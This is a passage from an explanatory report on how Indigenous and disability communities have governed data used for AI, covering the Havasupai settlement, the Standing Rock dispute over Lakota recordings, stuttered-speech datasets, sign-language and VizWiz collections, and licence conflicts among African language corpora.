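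The Havasupai Tribe and the Arizona Board of Regents settled in April 2010. Their joint statement (Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood samples, payments to 41 individual plaintiffs and access to university scholarships. The payments totalled $700,000, or about $17,000 each. The tribe had asked for $50 million, and the university had already spent $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits. Teaching slides from the NIH, the main US agency for medical research, list "funds for clinic and school" among the terms, but in the joint statement the board promised only to help the tribe look for outside money.

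The university's side is harder to report. *ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai Tribe over blood samples* (The State Press, 2010) quotes the board's chief legal adviser as saying that it had agreed not to discuss the case. Markow told the New York Times that she was "doing good science" and had permission for wider genetic studies. She also argued that an official investigation had found no misconduct and that the university had settled to avoid the cost of continuing. The form's wording gave her a reasonable case for the research on schizophrenia, which is a behavioural or medical disorder, but the research on migration from Asia went beyond the form because migration is not a disorder.

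Better terms would probably have changed the result for the Havasupai. One sentence limiting the research to diabetes, and requiring the council's approval for anything else, would have removed the ambiguity about which studies were allowed. Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* describes a stronger term, proposed by a Canadian geneticist in 2006, under which people lend their DNA for a particular study and take it back when the study ends. Stronger enforcement alone would have done little, because the tribe didn't know about the other studies for more than ten years. A second set of samples in Supai wouldn't have helped either while the university kept its own, so the tribe needed to hold the only set.

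As Mello and Wolf (2010) pointed out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later and possibly unrelated studies. The NIH slides use the case to teach the limits of broad consent. US rules for federally funded research, revised in 2017, now require consent forms to say whether researchers may reuse samples or data in later studies, with names removed, without asking again. A form that simply says they may do so meets the requirement. Many language archives have a similar problem with AI, because an old form that mentions "research and teaching" doesn't settle whether a developer may train a model on the recording.

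### Disputed ownership: the Lakota recordings

The Lakota Language Consortium is a non-profit that makes dictionaries, schoolbooks and apps for people learning Lakota. Its founders, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, are not Native. Much of its material came from elders of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation straddles North and South Dakota.

*Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024) reports that the falling-out began with a family request. Delores Taken Alive, an elder, had worked with Ullrich on the dictionary from 2005. After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray, a Lakota teacher, looked for every recording of her. The tribal radio station gave him its recordings. He says Ullrich told him that the Consortium couldn't share its own without a grant.

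Ray Taken Alive started posting daily language lessons on Facebook and soon received a copyright notice, although he says he used nothing that the Consortium had made. Nobody can own the Lakota language, so the notice was justified only if he had copied the Consortium's text or recordings. Some people did use its text openly. The Lakota Language Reclamation Project's 2021 post, *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, describes building an online lesson from the Consortium's grammar book "because those are our resources". Under copyright law, a court might well side with the Consortium on a lesson like that. Many people at Standing Rock object to that legal outcome as much as to the Consortium's behaviour.

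In May 2022 the tribal council voted to ban the Consortium and both founders from the reservation. The following March the founders and the Consortium's director filed an ethics complaint with South Dakota's education board against Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, accusing them of a malicious campaign of defamation. The board let both keep their teaching licences. Nine tribes had written in support of the couple. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, which had previously backed the Consortium, did not. The Consortium works with three schools on the Oglala Sioux reservation.

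In October 2024 the council voted to sue for the recordings and anything made from them. The case went to the tribe's own court, with six claims for breach of contract and one under the tribe's Cultural Resource Code of 2015. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 15 May, the Lakota Language Consortium says the speakers knowingly licensed their recordings in return for payment. It cites the tribe's own complaint, which mentions pay of up to $50 an hour. Ten speakers signed identical releases that gave the Consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use, and/or publish" the recordings in all current or future formats.

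The motion makes three arguments for throwing the case out:

- The contract claims are more than six years old, which is the limit under the tribe's own code. The tribe answers that time limits don't bind a government unless the law clearly says so.
- The 2015 code can't apply to anything that happened before the tribe passed it.
- The code covers only works that the tribe already owns. Otherwise, the Consortium argues, members would need the council's permission to sell a written story or a painting that names a Lakota landscape.

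The last argument is serious, because many members sell such work and the council could use a broad rule against people it dislikes. In mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, one of the Consortium's lawyers says its reading would still protect the tribe's cultural resources. But the code's definition explicitly allows for "intangible resources" that represent the language and oral history. If those words apply only to what the tribe owns by other means, they add very little. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

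The Consortium also says that in October 2022 it sent the tribe the twelve recordings at issue, with a free and irrevocable licence to use them. That is more than many archives have done, but the licence did not give the tribe ownership, and two years later the council was still asking for recordings and derived works. By 2024 most of the Consortium's board members were Native, so its defenders can fairly object when the dispute is described as outsiders against the Lakota.

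If Standing Rock had held copies from the start, Taken Alive would not have had to ask Ullrich for recordings of his own grandmother. According to DELAMAN's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Language and Culture Institute*, the tribe now has an online archive of material from institutions around the country, including sound recordings from the 1950s onwards. Its staff are producing word-for-word transcripts, which help students and could also train a speech recogniser.

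But a copy wouldn't have settled who could publish or sell the material. *Speaking Authorship*, a student article in the Cardozo Law Review, points out that the Consortium registered the copyrights in its name alone. The article proposes that US law should presume the tribe to be a joint author whenever a non-Indigenous person makes materials that document or teach its language. Under current US law, a joint author can generally use a work and license it to others without the other authors' consent, as long as it shares the profits with them. As a joint author, the tribe could have put the dictionary online without asking, but it couldn't have stopped the Consortium from licensing it to an AI company.

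Better releases would have given families and the tribe a right to copies on request, which would have made the refusal in 2020 a new breach, probably within the six-year limit. They would also have listed the permitted uses. The Consortium can argue that "all current or future formats" covers AI training, which few elders could have had in mind in 2007.

Standing Rock has advantages in enforcement that most communities lack, including its own court, a relevant statute and contracts with the other party, but more than four years after the ban it still has no judgment.

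### A partner that did not deliver: Māori place names

For Māori Language Week in 2017, Google, the phone company Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission ran a campaign called "Say it Tika" (*tika* means correct). The campaign produced a list of more than 67,000 place names for a planned app to help people pronounce them. According to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022), Google eventually told its partners that its voice platform couldn't recognise Māori, so there would be no app.

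Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media concluded that Māori need to help themselves, and said that big technology companies are sometimes more interested in marketing their products than in helping Indigenous people. He may be right about the motive, but Te Hiku was building its own speech tools, and overconfidence would explain the events just as well. Waatea News reports Google's reason without quoting Google or Vodafone, and doesn't say what either company had promised in writing.

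The technical problem was real, because an app that listens to a user and corrects her needs a speech recogniser, and Te Hiku did not collect the recordings for its own until 2018. But the partners could have released an app that simply played recordings of the names, without any AI. At five seconds a name, fluent speakers could have recorded the whole list in about 93 hours.

The obvious missing step was a test of a few hundred names before the campaign started, which would quickly have shown Google's engineers that the platform didn't support the language. The commission could also have asked for a delivery date, with a promise that the companies would pay somebody else to build the app if Google missed it. Suing afterwards would have achieved little without a financial loss to prove.

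With a copy of the list, the commission could have gone to another developer, though someone would still have had to supply the sound. Google developed a Māori voice for Maps with the same commission, and it arrived in 2026, almost nine years after the campaign. It's unclear whether the 2017 list played any part in it.

### Delayed access: First Nations health records in Ontario

The Sioux Lookout First Nations Health Authority is the data steward for 33 First Nations in northern Ontario. It works under OCAP, so on paper it has the right principles. Its policy analyst, Steffanie Petroni, described how they work in practice at a Chiefs of Ontario conference in Toronto in May 2026. Laskaris (2026), in *Data access delayed or denied has serious implications for First Nations*, reports her assessment of each part of OCAP:

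- Others acknowledge First Nations' ownership but don't always act on it.
- Outside bodies' approvals limit First Nations' control.
- Access comes with conditions and often arrives late.
- Most of the data are in systems that First Nations don't run.

Petroni's staff repeatedly draft data-sharing agreements and work through several organisations' procedures. Meanwhile, communities plan their health services with partial information and miss chances to act early. She said that when people know somebody has collected data about them but can't get the data, they start to question who the data are for.

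Laskaris names no agency and reports no government reply. He also gives no figures, so his article doesn't show whether a typical delay lasts weeks or years. An official would probably answer that the checks protect patients. That is a fair concern in a village of a few hundred people, where a table showing one case of a rare disease can identify the patient. It justifies care over what anyone publishes, but it's a weaker reason to withhold the numbers from the health authority that looks after the same patients.

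Unlike in the other cases, much of the delay here comes before any agreement is signed. There is no contract to enforce at that stage, and a nation that sued over every request would wait even longer. Petroni wants standard agreements that set out who is accountable, which would at least save her staff from starting again each time. I'd add a deadline for replies, because a standard form can go unanswered as long as any other. She also wants First Nations organisations to have governing authority over the data, so that they deal with agencies as partners with rights rather than as outside applicants. She thinks agencies could do all this under the existing law by applying it differently.

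A community-held copy would make the biggest difference here. Hospitals and clinics create new records every day, so the health authority would need a regular feed rather than a single delivery, along with secure computers and people to run them. The regional data centres that First Nations are still asking Ottawa to fund could provide this. Without a regular feed, the authority would also struggle to test whether a diagnostic AI system works for patients in its 33 communities.

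### Refusing the next request

A failed agreement affects people who had no part in it. Stanford Law School reports that the Havasupai case led other tribes to refuse to participate in research. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, told Context that many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. He said companies have no legal duty to pay a community for its data or give it access to the data they collect.

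Refusal is a sensible response to a partner with a bad record, but it also turns away researchers who have done nothing wrong. Tilousi told the New York Times that she was not against science and only wanted it "to be done right". Many Havasupai still had diabetes, and members said nobody had told them whether the research had found anything that could help.

Running Wolf suggested an Indigenous data cooperative that would pay communities for their data and speed up research. Such a cooperative could afford a lawyer to read the release forms and an engineer to test a partner's software before a campaign begins.

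## What has happened when disability communities governed AI data?

Disability organisations do not have their own territory or courts, as Standing Rock does, so in practice they can govern only the data that members choose to give them. People who stutter have tried this kind of governance more thoroughly than most other disability communities, and researchers, some of whom stutter, have followed their attempts closely.

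People who stutter need better speech recognisers. *Govern With, Not For* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found word error rates as high as 50 percent for people with severe stutters, about ten times the average for consumers. Developers train recognisers mostly on fluent speech, so to improve them they need recordings of people who stutter. Sharing a recording is risky because many people who stutter try to hide it, and a voice can identify the speaker even after the names are removed.

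### What people who stutter asked for

The study came partly from AImpower.org, a US non-profit that works on speech technology with people who stutter. The team interviewed eight advocates, six of whom stutter, and then surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. Respondents rated each item from 1 to 5.

| Item | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of screening who may use the data | 4.36 | 4.15 |
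| Importance of an easy way to delete one's data | 4.22 | 4.12 |
| Importance of a channel for questions and feedback | 4.27 | 3.98 |
| Importance of regular updates on how people use the data | 4.22 | 3.71 |
| Acceptance of commercial product development | 4.31 | 3.20 |

Li and colleagues write that the four protections scored between 4.0 and 4.4, although two of the American averages were a little lower. Every other purpose they asked about, such as research, advocacy and training speech therapists, scored above 4.3 in both countries.

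They stress how alike the two groups are, but the averages on commercial products are more than a point apart, so a licence that suited most of the Chinese respondents could easily put off the Americans. Age may explain part of the difference. Almost two-thirds of the Chinese respondents were between 25 and 34, compared with 29 percent of the Americans, and a quarter of the Americans were 45 or older.

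The Chinese respondents worried slightly more than the Americans about leaks, discriminatory technology and harmful AI-generated content, and both groups were reluctant to share recordings with for-profit companies. Perhaps people can want a product that works for them without trusting the company that makes it.

The survey doesn't show which protections people would give up if they had to. Respondents could call everything important without having to choose, but a volunteer group that screens every applicant has less time to send out updates. The team recruited through support and advocacy organisations, so it probably missed many people who avoid such groups, and they may have the most to lose from a leak.

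### Forms, refusals and a lost year

The interviews show what happens when small groups try to provide these protections. "Alex", an advocate given a pseudonym by Li and colleagues, helps run a non-profit that made the Library of Disfluent Voices, an open collection of recordings that celebrates stuttering. Contributors knew their voices would go online and that musicians would use them. The organisers were running out of time when they needed a release form, and Alex said of the wording, "Most of it came from ChatGPT, which we then adjusted."

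The resulting form allows very broad future uses. Alex realized only later that a technology company might also want the recordings. A university researcher wrote the broad form in the Havasupai case, whereas this group wanted to protect its contributors and made its form broad by accident. It hadn't yet found the money for a lawyer to improve it.

"Monica", who makes a podcast and a documentary about stuttering, adapted her form from one that a film-maker friend used. She is personally liable if somebody sues over a recording, so she wants to set up a company to protect herself once she can afford it.

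Two organisers of a large collection of Mandarin recordings spent nearly a year, with a lot of legal help, working out how to share them with researchers outside China without breaking the rules on personal data and cross-border transfers. Both had full-time jobs in technology companies, so they were better placed than most volunteers to handle this.

The two clearest successes both involve "Natalie", a professor who helps run one of the most widely used databases of disfluent speech. She refused a request to use its recordings in an art installation because people had given them for other purposes. She also removed a recording at a contributor's request, years after they had given it, although this couldn't affect copies already downloaded or models already trained.

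Natalie could rely on a university ethics board and tested consent forms, and Li and colleagues don't describe her as someone who stutters. The failures happened in small projects with few resources. In these cases, lawyers and staff seem to have helped contributors more than shared identity did. Li and colleagues conclude from the same evidence that grassroots groups need affordable consent templates and legal advice.

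The advocates also suggested changes that would take little effort. "Nancy", who runs a university stuttering lab, suggested letting each person choose what to share, for example sound but not video. "Eric" had once recorded his speech for a study and never heard what came of it, though an email would have been enough to tell him.

### A dataset that people who stutter made

StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, began as a podcast in 2020. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) follows its members as they build the first Mandarin dataset of stuttered speech. Two volunteers who stutter, Rong Gong in Austria and Lezhi Wang in the United States, did all the interviews on evenings and weekends. They accepted anyone who identified as a person who stutters and paid each participant 100 yuan (about $14). More than 40 people came forward within a few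 days.

Each session had half an hour of conversation and half an hour of reading voice commands aloud. Of the first 58 contributors, 55 answered a survey about why they took part. More than 80 percent put reasons such as the value of the project and helping the community among the most important, while money ranked near the bottom. For some, the session was a rare chance to talk to another person who stutters.

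The contributors' comfort caused a technical problem, because relaxed people stuttered less than usual. The interviewers sometimes encouraged contributors to stutter on purpose, or asked harder questions to make them a little nervous. About a third of those who answered a question on difficulties mentioned deliberate stuttering. It may also sound different from natural stuttering, which is a common objection to datasets that add artificial stutters to fluent speech.

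*AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presented the resulting dataset, which has about 50 hours of speech from 72 people, including the two interviewers. *Findings of the 2024 Mandarin Stuttering Event Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), a report on a public contest that used the recordings, puts 43 of the 70 interviewees in the mildest group and only ten in the most severe. *Multilingual Stutter Event Detection for English, German, and Mandarin Speech* (2026) still calls AS-70 the largest labelled collection of stuttered speech available for research.

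StammerTalk had no agreed way to decide who could use the recordings, and its two leaders disagreed. Gong wanted to release them under a non-commercial licence. Wang, who worried about privacy and the law, wanted to publish only analyses and models made from them. The contributors had consented to non-commercial uses, which allowed either plan. Gong's view largely prevailed, and other researchers now train and test models on the recordings themselves. Wang had good reason to be cautious, because the speakers talked about living with a stutter and nobody could be sure that removing names had made them anonymous.

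StammerTalk was also unregistered and had no legal status in any country. Under data protection law, a "data controller", usually a company or institution, is responsible for personal data. A few members took on that role and its legal risk. People often leave online communities, and these members may remain liable even if they leave the group.

The AS-70 dataset has been technically useful. In *Leveraging LLM for Stuttering Speech* (2025), a model given only the audio got 10.1 percent of characters wrong. Adding information about the stuttering reduced the error rate to 5.5 percent overall, and from 15.9 to 5.5 percent for the group with the most severe stuttering. The labels that mark each stutter therefore seem to matter as much as the hours of audio. *Our Collective Voices*, a later study of the dataset, also found that it could help reduce speech recognisers' bias towards fluent speech.

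### What counts as a stutter?

Somebody has to write those labels. The scheme behind most of these datasets has five types of event:

- A block is a moment when the speaker is stuck, often in silence.
- A prolongation stretches a sound, as in "mmmmommy".
- A sound repetition repeats part of a word.
- A word repetition repeats a whole word or phrase.
- An interjection is a filler, such as "um".

A Chinese data company labelled AS-70 free of charge. None of its annotators stuttered, so Gong trained them through three rounds of corrections. He still found some of the results unsatisfactory, though he thought the work was very good for people without the experience of stuttering. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that only one member of the quality control team stuttered.

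The most widely used English dataset of stuttered speech, SEP-28k, has over 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. Three annotators who weren't clinicians labelled each clip. Their agreement was 0.11 on prolongations and 0.25 on blocks, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, used some of these clips to test Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser at the centre of the Māori dispute. Whisper did significantly worse on stuttered speech than on fluent speech, and worst when people repeated sounds. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, found many labels they thought were wrong while preparing the test, and adjusted the labels on more than a quarter of the 2,621 clips in their sample.

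Tang and colleagues compared the old labels with the new and found that the original annotators had marked a prolongation in 288 clips where the researchers who stutter heard none, and had missed prolongations in 35 others. In the 288 clips, the speaker was often only thinking or drawing out a word for effect. A program that agreed with the researchers on every clip would be marked wrong on 323 clips, about one in eight, if tested on the original labels. The new labels are also open to dispute, because Sridhar did the relabelling largely alone.

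Transcripts raise the same difficulty for speech recognition. If someone gets stuck on the verb and says "I made made dinner", the reference transcript could contain either her exact words or what she meant to say. The word error rate depends on which version is used.

| Recogniser's output | Marked against "I made dinner" | Marked against "I made made dinner" |
|---|---|---|
| I made dinner | 0% | 25% |
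| I made made dinner | 33% | 0% |

Gong and colleagues kept the repetitions in AS-70's transcripts but removed the stuttered characters before scoring speech recognisers. This makes sense for voice commands, which don't need the repetitions, but it depends on accurate labels. If an annotator mistakes the emphasis in "it was very, very cold" for a stutter, the reference transcript loses a word, and a recogniser that transcribes the sentence perfectly is penalised for including it.

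Speakers don't always want a clean transcript. Tatianna, a small business owner who took part in the 2026 study, said that a job interviewer had mistaken her stutter for a lack of competence. She wished she had a record showing that it was a stutter. Tang and colleagues' participants mostly wanted to choose between a clean transcript and one that shows the stuttering, depending on the situation.

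Developers usually trim silence from recordings before training, so a recogniser learns to treat a silent block as the end of the sentence and cuts the speaker off. A transcript of the words won't show this mistake, but developers can test for it with a dataset that labels blocks.

### Co-writing the rules

Tang and colleagues had recordings of 51 English speakers who stutter, and tried to improve the labels by changing who wrote the labeling rules. Sridhar and Gong tested a draft of the rules on five minutes of speech, compared notes with the researchers and revised the draft. Two speech therapists, one of whom stutters, then used the revised draft on longer recordings and suggested changes. Four of the recorded speakers then reviewed the labels on their own speech.

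Much of what the team learned is hard to write down as a rule. In one clip, a speaker gets stuck on "how". One annotator marked a repeated word and a prolonged "h", which is roughly what a listener hears. Sridhar thought it was a block. He compared a prolongation to slowly pushing open a heavy door, and a block to bumping repeatedly against a jammed one.

Under the final rules, annotators must listen for breathing, check the parts of the recording that the software has marked as empty, and treat all the tips as prompts for thought. The rules also settle some cases by convention. For example, annotators should normally mark a repeated word when they can't tell whether a speaker has repeated a short word or only its first sound.

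Speakers still disagreed with the labels. Tatianna accepted that one moment sounded like a repetition, but she knew from experience that it was a block. Adedotun and Amina heard small fillers in their own speech that both annotators had missed. The two therapists also disagreed with each other, though neither thought the other was wrong.

The usual way to settle disagreements over labels is a majority vote, which would let two listeners overrule the person who was speaking. Tang and colleagues prefer a series of reviewers, each correcting the previous one's labels. Benji, who stutters and contributed recordings, and Kerrigan, a therapist who doesn't stutter, now review the labels for all the speakers.

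This gives contributors a larger role than AS-70 did, but a reviewing chain is slow, and only eight participants helped shape or check the rules. Tang and colleagues admit that their participants may have been better educated and more comfortable with technology than most people who stutter. They also haven't shown that a recogniser trained on the new labels makes fewer mistakes.

### Who owns a signed video?

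Tang and colleagues classify AS-70, ASL Citizen (a dataset of American Sign Language) and VizWiz (a collection of blind people's photographs) as disability-first datasets, meaning that they serve a disability community before any wider use. The term describes whom the data are for but not who controls them, and the three differ a lot on control.

Deaf people have a stronger claim to a shared heritage than most other disability communities, because they have their own languages. The UN disability convention recognises "sign languages and deaf culture" as part of a cultural identity. But deaf communities, like others, face doubt about who can speak for them, and most deaf children are born to hearing parents.

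Developers mainly get signing data by collecting videos already online or by asking signers to film themselves. In 2023 Google researchers published YouTube-ASL, a list of captioned YouTube videos with almost 1,000 hours of signing by more than 2,500 people. The signers or others had posted the videos, but not to train a translation system. That year, a team led by Microsoft released ASL Citizen, for which 52 signers agreed to film themselves. It has about 83,000 short videos covering 2,731 signs.

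The consented dataset is better than scraped YouTube video on consent, but it contains only single signs, so it suits a dictionary that users search by signing. Translating whole conversations requires connected signing, and YouTube has far more of it. Rejecting scraped video means either finding a way for a few dozen volunteers to replace it or accepting that translation will arrive later.

Ownership is unclear in both cases. The copyright in an online video usually belongs to whoever filmed it, who may be a hearing relative or a television company. The signer may have only privacy rights in it, and no deaf organisation has rights in it, because copyright doesn't cover a language. For ASL Citizen, signers consented individually and Microsoft distributes the files.

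Privacy is harder to protect in signing than in speech. Facial expressions are part of sign language grammar, so blurring the face removes some of the meaning. Tang and colleagues mention experiments with tools that disguise deaf people who share signing videos, but a disguise good enough to prevent recognition could also make the videos unsuitable for training.

Deaf critics have often said that hearing engineers misunderstand the problem. In 2016 two American students won a prize for gloves that turned signs into speech. Deaf people pointed out that the gloves couldn't detect facial movements, and that they required deaf people to wear equipment so that hearing people wouldn't have to learn anything. In 2024 Aashaka Desai and four colleagues published a deaf-led review of 101 recent papers on AI for sign languages. They found that the field relied on unrepresentative datasets and on labels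 with no basis in linguistics, and focused too much on communication barriers as hearing people imagine them.

A well-known German benchmark illustrates the first criticism. It consists of television weather forecasts that interpreters signed from spoken German. A system could do well on it and still fail to follow a casual conversation between two deaf friends. Desai and colleagues want deaf researchers to lead the field. That would change what researchers collect and measure, but deaf organisations would still have no power to refuse the use of a video.

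### Blind people's photographs

VizWiz began as a phone app that let blind people photograph something, such as a tin of food, ask aloud what it was, and soon get answers from sighted strangers. In 2018 researchers published more than 31,000 of these photographs with their questions for training and testing AI. Many others have used the collection since.

Li and Wu discuss VizWiz among datasets that researchers adapted from earlier uses, and warn that consent to the original service may not extend to new uses or wider sharing. A blind person who used an app to find out what was in a tin could reasonably see a permanent benchmark as a different use. On the other hand, blind people are among those who gain most from better image recognition, and an app's users are hard to contact years later.

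A sighted person has to check blind photographers' pictures for private details, because the photographers may not know that a letter or a pill bottle is in the frame. Tang and colleagues report that hired online workers and the researchers' own experts disagreed more than 40 percent of the time about whether a photograph had a privacy or quality problem, so this kind of screening could easily miss private details. A blind people's organisation that governed such a collection would therefore need sighted staff it trusted, which makes complete independence an unrealistic aim here.

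The sighted workers also wrote the answer key, and they all agreed on only 9 percent of the questions. They may not know what a blind person wants to be told. If the answer in the key is "a tin of soup", a model gets no extra credit for reading out the flavour and the expiry date, although the user could need exactly those details. Another research team has since surveyed blind people and relabelled part of VizWiz with information that the original workers had left out.

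ORBIT, another collection by blind and low-vision people, avoided the consent problem because contributors knew from the start that their videos would be used for AI. They filmed their own belongings to help build a recogniser that each user could teach.

### Recordings for technology companies

The Speech Accessibility Project, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works on a much larger scale than StammerTalk. It started in 2022 with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and it pays people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy to record their speech. The university keeps the recordings, removes names, and shares them with the supporting companies. Others can apply for access and sign an agreement on how they will use the recordings.

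The agreement gives companies a large set of recordings with clear permission, which is what they most want. It gives contributors some protection, because the university can turn applicants away and companies are bound by contract to keep their promises, but disabled people don't make those decisions as a group.

The project has handled testing well. In a 2025 contest, teams trained models on its recordings and submitted them to the organisers, who tested them on recordings the teams had never heard. The best entry got about 8 percent of words wrong. The contest is evidence that this kind of private testing, which would suit Te Hiku's benchmark, can work.

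In July 2025 the university and AImpower agreed to recruit people who stutter, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *project partnering with aimpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025). AImpower quoted "Nothing About Us Without Us" in support of the agreement. The announcement mentions no terms for companies and no role for people who stutter in deciding which companies get their recordings.

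That omission matters because a survey by AImpower's own researchers, Li and colleagues, published that October, found that American respondents' acceptance of commercial products was barely above the middle of the scale. Only some Americans who stutter will be glad to help Apple or Amazon understand them. The partners could ask each contributor separately about research and commercial use, publish a list of the companies that have the recordings, and report each year how much those companies' error rates have fallen for people who stutter.

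### Pictures that three organisations chose

AI image generators draw disabled people badly, and the usual automatic scores don't always catch it. Some scores reward pictures of Braille displays made of paper. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft asked three disability organisations to define a good picture. The organisations represent blind and low-vision learners in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States.

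Microsoft paid the organisations, and a lead from each worked on the project three days a week for three months. Using a prototype called the Community Library Creator, the leads began by choosing about ten pictures that represented their members well and explaining each choice. They then narrowed the themes, consulted members, and collected a library of 400 images with descriptions. The descriptions explained why each picture was good, so they recorded values as well as objects.

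Members didn't always agree. At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 blind and low-vision city residents worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The project lead didn't want to decide for rural members, so he went to meet them, found many blind farmers, and added farming as a theme. The two dwarfism organisations chose different names for their members and different priorities. The Americans emphasised family and celebration, while the Kenyans wanted pictures of education and professional success.

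The organisations also developed their own ways of handling consent. The blind learners' organisation excluded pictures that showed strangers. Adult members of the American group donated photographs from their own childhoods so that the group could have pictures of children without asking parents for consent.

For the evaluation, Microsoft used an OpenAI model to turn the leads' descriptions into written prompts. It gave 100 prompts from each library to three image generators, which produced about 300 pictures for each lead to rate from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One picture showed a teacher of short stature at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead liked the blackboard but thought the woman looked like a child in uniform. She also noticed that a person could fall off the stool because it had only one step and didn't fold, which a reviewer without dwarfism would probably have missed.

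She rated the picture "bad". The score alone doesn't show whether the problem was the body, the clothes or the stool, and she didn't have to write a comment. Microsoft hopes to use such ratings to train an evaluator model, a program that judges new pictures as the community would. If it is trained mainly on single scores, it may learn that certain pictures are bad but not why.

The organisations therefore had real influence over what was tested, and some over how it was measured. They defined good representation, supplied the material for the prompts and gave the scores. Microsoft chose the five-point scale, the three generators and the balanced structure of the libraries. It also removed clearly offensive pictures before the leads saw them, including some that made adults with dwarfism look like infants. This spared the leads distress, but it means the ratings can't show how often a generator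 produces such pictures. Thieme and colleagues now think people should be able to choose how much negative material they see, which would be better than Microsoft deciding for them.

The leads' ratings had no effect on whether anyone could release a generator. Two of the three generators came from OpenAI and Google, which weren't parties to the project, and no company had agreed to a minimum score. Only one lead per organisation gave ratings, even for a library that dozens of members had discussed.

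The American lead nevertheless called the chance to decide how her community appears "life changing". Her organisation had agreed from the start to publish its picture library as an open dataset. Microsoft hasn't yet built the evaluator model, and another company could use the same pictures to build one first and set its own passing score.

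## Does holding data back leave communities with worse AI?

The most serious objection to community control is that it leaves the community itself with worse AI. AI models learn from examples, and a small language has few. If its speakers withhold them, models will handle the language badly or not at all. The big companies' products are also already on people's phones, so people may be used to them by the time a community tool arrives five years later.

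African languages are short of training data. FineWeb2 is a cleaned-up collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages, which developers use to train language models. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) counts over 4 billion non-English documents in it. Russian alone makes up 13.3 percent of them, while all the African languages together make up less than 0.5 percent.

Models do worse in languages with little text. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on exam-style questions in three languages. The best, OpenAI's o1, scored 92.8 percent in English, 88.8 percent in Latvian and 70.8 percent in Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) warns of "algorithmic language extinction" for languages that models leave out, but it also recommends agreements that let communities restrict the use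 of their data.

Scientists also object that other researchers can't build on data they can't get, or check results like Te Hiku's 92 percent. Sharing data has also worked. AmericasNLP, a series of contests on Indigenous languages of the Americas, publishes translated sentences and common tests. *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (2026), a paper from one of the entrants, credits the contests with much of the progress in machine translation for these languages. The strong entries have typically started from large multilingual models that others had trained and released.

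### Open licences that can't be combined

The last scientific objection is that special licences create datasets that nobody can legally combine. Even the standard licences do this. Suppose a researcher wants to merge two collections of text and publish the result. The first is under CC BY-SA, so she must release the merged collection on the same terms, which let anyone sell it. The second is under CC BY-NC, which forbids commercial use. No licence satisfies both, so she can't publish the merged collection.

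In June 2026, van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, checked the licences of more than twenty families of African text and speech collections. He sorted the licences into six tiers of compatibility and worked through three languages: Kituba, Zarma and Moore. He documents four ways in which collections fail:

- OPUS, a public library of translated texts, removed the JW300 collection after a legal audit confirmed that it broke the source's terms of service.
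- The makers of WAXAL describe it as CC BY 4.0, but its own page on Hugging Face contradicts them.
- Tanzil has a CC BY label and a separate clause against derivatives. Under that clause nobody may share a version with grammatical notes, or one split into the small units that models read.
- The Congolese Radio Corpus consists of links to recordings, and 402 of the 405 links are dead.

*The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (October 2026), a Yorùbá collection, took about 11,000 of its 24,905 sentences from two non-commercial datasets. Sentences were then shortened or split, and names were changed. An attempt to separate the borrowed sentences again found only 65 exact matches and 921 partial ones, so the whole collection was put under a non-commercial licence, including the roughly 14,000 sentences that came from elsewhere.

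None of these problems came from a community licence, but community licences would add to them. NOODL and the non-commercial version of Esethu both require people to share adaptations on the same terms, so nobody could publish a merged Dholuo and isiXhosa corpus without special permission. A community steward who answers email can give that permission, which is probably impossible to get for the 402 dead links. The easiest improvement would be for the people who write community licences to agree to recognise each other's terms.

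### General models against dedicated ones

The prediction that big companies would reach users first has come true for written Māori. According to Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), an excerpt from an IEEE Spectrum article, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all write the standard form of the language fluently. The companies trained them on text and audio produced by Māori communities and academics, which they took without permission. Te Hiku's refusal to release its archive didn't prevent this, and doesn't seem to have made the chatbots' Māori noticeably worse.

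The evidence on speech recognition is less settled. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, describes Whisper large-v3 as so good at Māori that the researchers didn't try to improve it. They tested only a handful of recordings and measured no error rate. In one recording, the speaker says that people have a single ancestor (*tupuna*). Whisper wrote the plural, *tūpuna*, and dropped the last three words of the sentence. The report's summary credits Whisper with 96 percent accuracy, but the only matching figure in its tests is the software's 96 percent confidence that this clip was in Māori. In Te Hiku's own comparison, its model did better than Whisper, but no independent test appears to have settled which is better.

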